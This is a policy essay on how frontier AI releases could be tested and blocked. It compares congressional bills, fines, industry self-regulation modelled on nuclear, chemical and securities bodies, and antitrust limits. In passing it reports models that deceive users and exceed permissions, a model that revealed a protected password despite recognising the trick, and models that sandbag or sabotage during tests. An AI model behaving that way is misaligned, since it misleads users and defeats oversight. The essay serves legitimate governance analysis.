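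The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. A pre-release test measures what a model can do, but the harm usually depends on what someone later does with it. Suppose good evidence shows that releasing a model would raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack over the next year from 1% to 3%. Many people would want to stop that release. But a judge could reasonably decide that the risk is foreseeable but not imminent, because nobody has identified an attacker or a date for an attack.

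Some critics think the draft would be worse than no law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. That is plausible. In June the Commerce Department stopped two models with a letter, without first having to convince a judge. If Congress passed a law specifying exactly when the government may block a model, a company that received another such letter could argue that Congress had meant to rule out other ways of blocking one.

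Anthropic told *Politico* that the draft represents the proposals it has advocated since June. Both versions contain a power to block, but the June framework, as Khan describes it, ties that power to a failed test, while the October draft requires the government to show that a catastrophe is close. A model could fail many sensible tests without meeting the October condition. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld for deceiving users and exceeding its permissions, probably wouldn't have met it.

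Anthropic has a fair argument for a demanding standard. It lost two products for more than two weeks over a security concern that, by its account, officials explained only verbally. A court hearing would protect companies from restrictions like that, but it would also protect a company whose model really is dangerous. Anthropic's draft does much more to prevent such restrictions than to stop the release of dangerous models.

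In his November essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei went further than the draft. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one.

That wait would apply before any public release, because a company can start using a model for research as soon as training ends. Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1 and plans to release it on June 1. If its staff start using the model immediately, by June it will have spent three months writing code and running experiments for its successor. A regulator that refuses permission in June protects the public from the first model but does nothing about whatever that model has already put into the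 second. With a 90-day wait, the model could not start that work until May 30, and evaluators could use the time to look for the kind of sabotage that worries Apollo Research.

A waiting period is useful only if someone can extend it. If evaluators find on day 80 that the model has been hiding its abilities, but the law still lets the company start using it on day 91, the finding can't stop the company, which is the same fault as in OpenAI's blueprint. The power Amodei proposes to block risky training could fix this. The law would also have to define "much stronger", and inspectors would need a way to tell whether the company's researchers had started using the model early.

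### Proposals that would block a bad model

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe AI models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that the draft would also impose a duty of care and override state AI laws. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Courts usually enforce such duties after somebody has been hurt, so the blocking power is the part of the draft that could stop a release.

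Two days later ARI and a coalition of other groups wrote to Thune and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. They wanted the law to let the government set binding safety standards itself, to require independent audits and to leave states free to go further. Standards matter to the power to block a release because, if the law doesn't describe an unsafe model, officials will be tempted to decide case by case, and a company whose release is blocked will have a good argument that the decision was arbitrary.

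The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would require models to meet standards set by the government. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three serious House and Senate bills. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also go beyond Amodei's wait by limiting how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and requiring a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and his colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

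*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". "Immediate" resembles Anthropic's "imminent", but it limits only the emergency power, so the Secretary could still use the ordinary process to block a model that poses a less urgent danger.

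Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug law because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. The FRONTIER Act, the third bill, would also let the government block a release, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's disclosure rules would continue to apply while the federal system was being set up. This avoids the gap Khan found in OpenAI's blueprint.

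The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute published on December 4, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys systems that could, for instance, enable cyberattacks or help build chemical or biological weapons. It would ban the most dangerous systems outright. A developer could dispute whether the ban covers its system, but could not get a banned system released by adding safeguards.

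A House bill called the AI Kill Switch Act focuses on the response after something has gone wrong. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, regulators could reduce a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown, depending on the severity of the threat. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep the model's weights and records for investigators. The range of measures is useful because an official whose only option is a complete shutdown may hesitate too long over a moderate danger.

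| Proposal | What comes before release | What could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | For models above 10²⁶ operations, the developer joins the Energy Department's testing programme; no fixed lead time | Only a refusal to take part, with a fine of at least $1 million a day |
| S. 5061 (Warner) | For models with dangerous capabilities, the NSA gets access 21 days ahead | Only a failure to give access, with a fine of at least $100,000 a day |
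| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI evaluates the model by a deadline | Nothing CAISI finds; if it misses the deadline, the developer may go ahead |
| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators assess developers and models periodically | A court, if the government shows an imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | The developer has a duty of care | The government, if it finds the model unsafe |
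| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model before internal or external use | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations test the model | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent testers examine the system before use or deployment | An outright ban on the most dangerous systems |

### What the fines would cost

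A fine of $1 million a day would be enormous for most businesses. A developer that kept a model on sale for 30 days in breach of S. 2938 would be fined at least $30 million. Under S. 5061, the minimum would be $3 million, assuming the developer didn't use its seven days to comply.

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer with exactly that revenue takes in about $41 million in 30 days. The minimum penalty under S. 5061 would cost it 7% of that 30-day revenue, and the minimum under S. 2938 about 73%. The S. 2938 penalty would hurt, since the company also has to pay for staff and data centres.

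If one of the largest developers earned $20 billion a year, an illustrative figure, it would earn about $55 million a day and $1.6 billion in 30 days. The same two fines would take 0.2% and 1.8%. The fine under S. 2938 exceeds a company's daily revenue only if the company earns less than $365 million a year, which would make it too small for California's main duties to apply.

These sums may understate the deterrent. Both bills set minimum fines, so a court could impose more, and a company that openly broke a federal safety law would probably lose customers. Revenue from older models also shouldn't count as a benefit of breaking the law, because the company would have earned it anyway. But a company deciding whether to wait 21 days for the NSA would compare the fine with the value of launching before a competitor, which could be very large.

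The House's kill-switch bill sets higher penalties. According to Lieu's office, the maximum is $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. Thirty days of defiance could therefore cost $600 million, which is also the EU's maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, for the hypothetical company with $20 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum would rise as the company grew, but Congress would have to keep amending the bill's fixed sums to keep pace. Penalties under Anthropic's June proposal would also rise with revenue.

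A fine also works best on a company that wants to stay in business under the same regulator. Under American drug law, the government can go beyond fines by seizing an unapproved drug and jailing the people who sell it. Neither S. 2938 nor S. 5061 has an equivalent to seizure. Under S. 5061, a developer can escape the fine only by withdrawing the model, but it can choose to pay and keep the model on sale.

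### Approval, stop orders and injunctions

A government can use three kinds of legal power to make a test result stop a release. It can require approval before release, let an official order a company to stop, or ask a court for an injunction, a judge's order to do or not do something.

| Power | Who must prove what | What happens to the model meanwhile | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | It stays off the market | As slow as the review, but the public is protected throughout |
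| Stop order | An official must find the danger that the law describes; the company can challenge the finding | It is available until the order and usually unavailable during the challenge | Hours or days once officials have evidence |
| Injunction | The government must convince a judge | The company can release it until the judge rules | Days for an emergency order, often weeks or months for a longer one |

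The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with frontier models. Suppose examiners make 3,000 attempts to get Heron to help with a serious attack, and two succeed. Experts disagree about whether the attacks would work outside the laboratory. Under an approval rule, the regulator can refuse approval without settling that disagreement, because the company has not shown that Heron is safe.

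To issue a stop order, an official has to decide that two successes in 3,000 amount to the kind of danger the law describes. A cautious Secretary might, but one worried about losing to China might not. If the order were issued, the company could go to court, but Heron would normally be off the market during the case.

If the government needs an injunction under Anthropic's October standard, it has to persuade a judge that Heron poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The company's lawyers would call the experts who think the attacks wouldn't work. The government would probably lose, and Heron would go on sale even though the same test results blocked its release under an approval rule.

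Stop orders and injunctions also depend on officials learning of the danger in time. The Commerce Department acted quickly in June because Amazon's researchers had found a problem. Without early access, officials can start gathering evidence only when the public gets the model. Warner's 21 days of early access would therefore be much more useful with a stop order than they are in S. 5061. If the NSA found a problem, another official could act on it before the launch.

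Neither power helps much with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. The government has to decide before release, and prior approval is the only one of the three powers that guarantees this.

Prior approval lets a slow or timid regulator keep a good model from the public without ever having to justify itself to a judge. Stop orders can also be abused, because an official could use one to punish a company the White House dislikes. Requiring a court hearing within a few days of the order would limit that abuse while keeping the model off sale until the hearing.

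The government could combine all three, as drug law does. Drug law allows immediate suspension only when a hazard is imminent. That requirement is less harmful there than in Anthropic's draft, because it applies to drugs that have already passed a review. An AI law could likewise require the developer to prove safety before release and the government to prove danger afterwards.

### Where the bills stand

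None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, shows no action since and only two cosponsors. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's S. 5061 was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. Cruz's objection stopped the 45-day bill.

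The strongest proposals were only days old. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one. Hashim and his colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act is the only one of their three bills with formal Republican support. Jay Obernolte, who helped write the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version.

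The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the full system would begin in September 2028. Until then, the government could order a halt in an emergency, but no general rule would require a model to pass a test before release.

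## Does voluntary or mutual testing hold up in other industries?

While Congress decides whether to make tests binding, AI companies have offered to police one another. Two of them tried it in 2025, and three are planning a permanent body to do it. Nuclear operators, chemical makers and stockbrokers have done something similar for decades, and their results have varied widely.

### Two rivals test each other

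In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already on the market. OpenAI reached the Claude models through the public developer interface, though both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

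In one set of tests, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. On the easier version, o3 and both Claude models got perfect scores. The written examples were sometimes more informative than the scores. In one, Opus 4 recognised the trick, wrote in its reasoning that it should not give up the password, and then printed it anyway.

The Claude models were weaker than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 did best on those tests.

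In Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. But Anthropic also judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4, and Claude models were more successful at subtle sabotage than OpenAI's.

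Each company published unflattering findings about itself as well as its rival, which is a good sign. Anthropic argued that no single research team can think of every useful test, and a rival is one of the few outsiders with the skill and computing power to add good ones.

The scores are harder to compare than they look. For one test, people had spent hours finding prompts that defeated particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts on Claude. This tests whether Claude shares those models' weaknesses, but could easily miss weaknesses that only Claude has.

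Neither company could make the other do anything. Each tested only models that were already public, so a terrible result could not have delayed a launch. GPT-5, released that August before OpenAI published its findings, was not part of the exercise. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's criticisms generally matched its own research priorities and that GPT-5 had improved on several of them, but it could have ignored the criticisms if it had disagreed. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour unless someone also makes the companies fix what the testers find.

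Elon Musk wants mutual testing to go further. In July 2026 he suggested that the heads of the leading companies discuss safety on a call every few weeks, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. By September he was calling for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release. Such tests would come early enough to affect the release, but they would also expose a company's most valuable secret to competitors eager to copy it.

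### From a federal watchdog to a private club

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a way round that problem on July 14, 2026. A separate body would test the models. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

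Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from the industry, because testing on this scale requires expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began meeting that same month. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the companies should set up the standards body without government backing, while Amodei's plan required the government to be involved, according to JRJ's *AI giants in talks since July on a standards body* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15.

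By late September Altman's version had won, mostly by default. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Li's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with an AI safety organisation*, a Chinese article based on that report, says the White House had earlier drafted an order for a joint public and private body, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed new rules. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

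The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and work out how companies should carry out their existing promises. The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself or leave that to CAISI. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round.

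Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. The White House Accord, signed days later, set no penalty either. Hassabis had initially used FINRA as a model. FINRA is a private body that a federal agency oversees, but the plan now had no agency overseeing the authority.

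### Nuclear power: hostages of each other

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators caught it in time. The lesson never reached the people running Three Mile Island.

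A presidential commission told the nuclear power industry to set and enforce its own standards. Before the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is still the best account of why INPO worked.

INPO collects reports of mishaps and sends the lessons to every plant. It also inspects each plant roughly every two years, sending a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants for about two weeks. They watch crews work, question managers and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which are meant to go well beyond the legal minimum. The team presents its criticisms to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Rees describes a closed annual meeting at which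 the chief executives learned how one another's plants had done, so a poor rating could embarrass an executive in front of peers.

The book's title refers to the industry's belief that a serious accident at any plant could shut down all of them. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all other reactors must contribute, and they can now owe more than $150 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.5 billion for another company's accident, however well it ran its own plants. The utilities' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

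Even so, embarrassment and money were not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a letter harshly criticising their management. The president resigned and the chairman retired early. Rees takes this as evidence that INPO's private pressure depended on a public agency that could close a plant.

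Safety did improve. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from around seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. It is hard to say how much of that was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every utility joined INPO, which left researchers no non-members for comparison.

INPO and the NRC also both missed a hole in the reactor's steel lid at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the early warning in 1977. Workers repairing the reactor found it in March 2002. Leaking acid had eaten about six inches into the lid, leaving a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure.

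The public also can't check INPO's work, because its plant reports are confidential. When a campaign group sued for reports that INPO had given the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could keep them secret. Managers are probably franker with inspectors who won't publish what they hear. But if frontier AI inspections were secret too, outsiders would have to rely on the companies to tell them about problems, as they did with OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins.

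### Chemicals: promises without penalties

In December 1984, a leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Companies promised to follow codes of practice on preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely, planning for emergencies and talking to their neighbours, but no outsider had to check whether they did.

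Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a 2000 article, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Some were members of the association, but most were not. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants must report how much of each listed chemical they release.

King and Lenox weighted the releases by toxicity, because a kilogram of one chemical can do far more harm than a kilogram of another. Big plants also release more than small ones, and some kinds of chemical manufacturing are inherently dirty. To account for this, the researchers estimated how much a typical plant of a given size and line of business would release, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. If plants of one type with 200 workers typically release 10 weighted tonnes,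 one that releases 20 is dirty for its type, even if it releases less than a giant refinery.

Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and although they had the most room to improve, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. The association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the expense of following the codes to others.

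A 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result with data up to 2001. They tried to correct for the differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The same two economists also looked at accidents, where the programme seems to have worked very well. They estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction from about 4.3 to about 1.3.

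These seemingly contradictory results may be compatible. An explosion makes the news and damages the reputation of every chemical company, so members have good reason to help one another prevent one. Hardly anyone notices if a plant's routine emissions fall by 2% a year instead of 4%. If that explanation is right, self-regulation works best at preventing failures that the public blames on the whole industry.

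In the 2000s the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. King and Lenox's data stop in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001, so neither pollution study can show whether that helped. Evidence from a different scheme is mildly encouraging. *Covenants with Weak Swords*, a 2005 study by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, found that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Still, auditors who certify a management system check whether a company has procedures and follows them, so a plant can pass and still pollute heavily.

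Penalties also affect who joins. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' environmental programmes. Those without credible penalties tended to attract the dirtier companies in their industries, while a forestry programme that had expelled members attracted cleaner ones. An AI standards body with no penalties might therefore appeal most to the developers with the weakest safety practices, at least once membership became a selling point.

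### Securities: a club that brokers cannot leave

FINRA can enforce its rules without relying on its members' goodwill. It writes rules for about 3,300 brokerage firms, examines the firms and runs disciplinary hearings. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar an individual broker from working for any member firm.

A firm that dislikes this can't resign and carry on, because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. Congress set up this kind of association in 1938. In 1983 it ended the main alternative to membership, which was registering directly with the SEC, so expulsion now generally puts a firm out of business.

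FINRA relies heavily on the threat of expulsion to enforce its fines. In *Fiero v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA had no power to sue a former member for an unpaid fine. Firms pay because they want to remain members. If an AI standards body could fine its members but expulsion wouldn't hurt them, paying the fines would be voluntary in practice.

The SEC supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, inspects its work, hears appeals from firms and brokers it has punished, and can revoke its registration. This oversight protects FINRA's members as well as the public. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court in 2024 stopped FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. If Congress made membership of an AI body compulsory, the courts would probably want a government agency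 to review its harshest penalties too.

FINRA's record on enforcement is mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public disciplinary records to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of the advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some large firms more than 15% did. Around half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that half found work in the industry again within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

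A tougher regulator would presumably have barred more of them. But the study doesn't show that FINRA achieves nothing, since it has no comparable group of American brokers outside FINRA, and some of the recorded misconduct consists of complaints that firms settled. It does show that a regulator with the power to expel people may not always use it. FINRA at least publishes enough for researchers to check this, which INPO does not.

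Hassabis's comparison to FINRA is also inexact. FINRA examines how firms behave but does not test whether a new investment is safe before a broker sells it, so it offers no precedent for a body that tests every frontier model.

### Would it work for frontier AI?

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals before certification | Securities | Frontier AI under the September plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 50 utilities at the start | Fewer than 200 companies | About 3,300 firms | Three founders |
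| Shared blame | Very strong, and partly written into law | Strong for accidents, weak for routine pollution | Moderate | Strong for a catastrophe, weak for ordinary faults |
| Cost of expulsion | Loss of insurance and trouble with the regulator | None in practice | The whole business | Some embarrassment |
| Public regulator behind the body | The NRC, which can close a plant | None enforcing the codes | The SEC | None |
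| Competition between members | Little | Considerable | Intense | Intense |

The small number of frontier developers helps, because three companies can agree on a test quickly and each will notice if another stops cooperating. But the three founders don't make every dangerous model, whereas INPO's members ran every commercial reactor in the country. Musk's xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers would be outside the group at first, as would most companies that publish their weights. A careless outsider could still cause a disaster, however well the members behaved.

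Blame spreads from one AI company to another. The Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's failure, but it prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A smaller failure, however, can help a competitor, because a business that stops trusting one AI model can switch to a rival's the same afternoon, whereas a household in the 1980s could not switch electricity companies. A mutual body would therefore probably be better at preventing catastrophes than at dealing with a model that lies to its users about finished work, the fault that made OpenAI withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The chemical industry's good record on accidents and bad record on pollution is consistent with this.

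The plan's weakest point is that expulsion might cost an AI company less than compliance. Suppose a member's new model fails the body's tests, and waiting three months to fix it would cost $500 million in lost sales. If leaving the body costs $50 million in bad publicity, the company will be tempted to leave. A broker facing the same choice would lose its whole business by leaving, so it complies.

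Governments and insurers could make expulsion a stronger penalty without a new regulator. Governments could buy AI only from members, and insurers could refuse to cover anyone else. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, notes that insurers often belong to standards organisations and sometimes decline to insure products that fail the standards. Pressure from insurers helped in nuclear power partly because utilities needed the cover, but the largest AI companies may be rich enough to go without it.

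Peach Bottom suggests that the body would also need an agency it could turn to when a member ignored it. The closest thing the United States has now is the Commerce Department's export controls, which rest on uncertain law. The European Commission can withdraw a model from its own market, and it could use a bad report from the standards body as evidence. A federal power to block releases, like the ones in the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would help the most because it would give members a reason to listen to their own inspectors first.

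Competition can also bias mutual testing. A company that tests a rival's model gains if the launch is delayed, so it might be too harsh. Or the two companies might go easy on each other because each knows the other will test its next model. At INPO, permanent staff led the inspections, and the visiting experts came from utilities that mostly served separate regions, so they lost nothing by helping another utility.

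The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that the offshore drilling industry create a safety body like INPO, the nuclear power industry's own. But it warned that oil companies compete more fiercely than nuclear utilities did and guard their technology more closely. It also thought the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, was the wrong organisation to run it, but the industry set up its new safety centre inside the institute.

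Stockbrokers compete at least as hard as AI companies, and FINRA, their self-regulatory body, still functions. Competition seems to make self-regulation fail mainly when a company can get ahead by breaking the rules or leaving the body that enforces them. Compulsory membership prevents companies from leaving, and only Congress can require it.

### The antitrust question

American antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint decision by AI companies to hold back a dangerous model could look a lot like such an agreement. In a September blog post, *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) distinguishes between two things the companies might do.

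He thinks the courts would probably object if AI companies simply agreed to slow down. Companies that want to maximise profit can't be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation, and would be likely to choose much less than the public needs. In an ugly precedent from 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled by promising not to. Hassabis's suggestion that the body might coordinate a slowdown is uncomfortably close to this kind of agreement, even if the motive is much better.

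Setting safety standards is far less risky. Courts weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and nearly always uphold a reasonable one. In Hovenkamp's leading example, a manufacturer of commercial refrigerators sued because a standards body had rejected its design. The court said the manufacturer had to show that the body had discriminated against it or behaved in a plainly unreasonable and anticompetitive way. Members may also agree not to release a product the body has identified as unsafe, so a properly run AI body could set a pass mark.

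The danger is that members write the standard to hurt a competitor. In the *Allied Tube* case, makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring in buildings, organised votes inside a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit, which is now widely used, out of its code. In *Hydrolevel*, people connected with one company used a false safety claim to turn a standards organisation against a competitor's device.

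Something similar could happen in AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell closed models, and a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a model after release would exclude every open-weight competitor. Because irreversible release really is more dangerous, a court would have trouble telling whether the rule was meant to protect safety or market share. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with those developers, so it has an interest in making the accusation. Publishing the reasons for each standard and giving smaller developers a vote would make the accusation harder to sustain.

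Some in the industry want Congress to grant an exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would protect AI companies when they share information about threats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". On Hovenkamp's account, the companies could do a lot without one. But an exemption for sharing information might not cover the harder case, in which several companies agree to hold back their models.

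Government supervision offers better protection against antitrust suits. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut off his direct telephone lines without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that order, so antitrust law applied. Twelve years later the Court rejected a challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions, even though they were plainly price-fixing, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of them. When Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up on federal oversight, they lost this antitrust defence as well as the agency that could have enforced their rules.

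## Who should run the tests, and does it matter who pays?

A standards body run by AI companies would depend on funding from the developers it examined. Governments could instead test models in their own laboratory, license private evaluators, or have developers let outside evaluators work inside the company. Other industries have tried public, private and in-house inspectors. Failures in those industries had less to do with the type of inspector than with who picked the inspectors, who paid them and how much they were allowed to see.

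### A government laboratory

CAISI already tests models, so the simplest plan is to have it run all the tests. Its examiners have no clients to lose, and it can compare the unreleased models of competing developers, which the developers can't do themselves. Sexton adds that a government tester can use classified information more easily than a private company can. CAISI also belongs to the same department as the office that administers export controls.

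But CAISI's budget is only $15 million. If a researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for 50 researchers and leave nothing for computing, and AI companies often pay such researchers far more. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported funding of about £66 million a year, more than five times as much, and over 100 technical staff, even though most of the models it tests come from American companies.

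Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, a figure he takes from the America First Policy Institute and an early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act. That isn't much by the industry's standards. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top category has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so $100 million would be at most about 3% of one such company's average annual AI spending.

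More money would not protect CAISI from political pressure. It answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president, so an administration could push it to pass a friendly company's model or block an unfriendly one's.

### Private evaluators with a licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which developed an idea they had first published in 2019. The government would set a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would devise ways of achieving it and apply for licences. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The government would check whether each regulator's clients were meeting the target, and take away the licences of regulators that failed.

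The best argument for this plan is that nobody yet knows how to test frontier models well. Several evaluators competing for business would try different methods, and they could pay salaries that a government laboratory can't. But the plan relies on the government being able to measure outcomes. The government can count car crashes every month, but if an AI evaluator is careless about a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year, its record will probably look perfect for decades.

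The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a version of this idea into law. Under the text introduced in July, which the sponsors have since revised, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organizations". Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and that their methods were adequate. The requirement to use a licensed organization would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years.

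The developer chooses its own evaluator from those with a licence. The bill requires it to "retain" one and has no rule about the fee, so the developer would presumably pay, as Sexton assumes. For a separate yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework, the bill lets the company pay but forbids payment that depends on the result. The bill has no equivalent provision for licensed evaluators, although the Under Secretary would have to write rules on their conflicts of interest and make them disclose their funding.

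The evaluator gets broad access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and can examine how the developer uses its models internally. At least every six months, it must send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the evaluator has another seven days to say whether the fixes are good enough.

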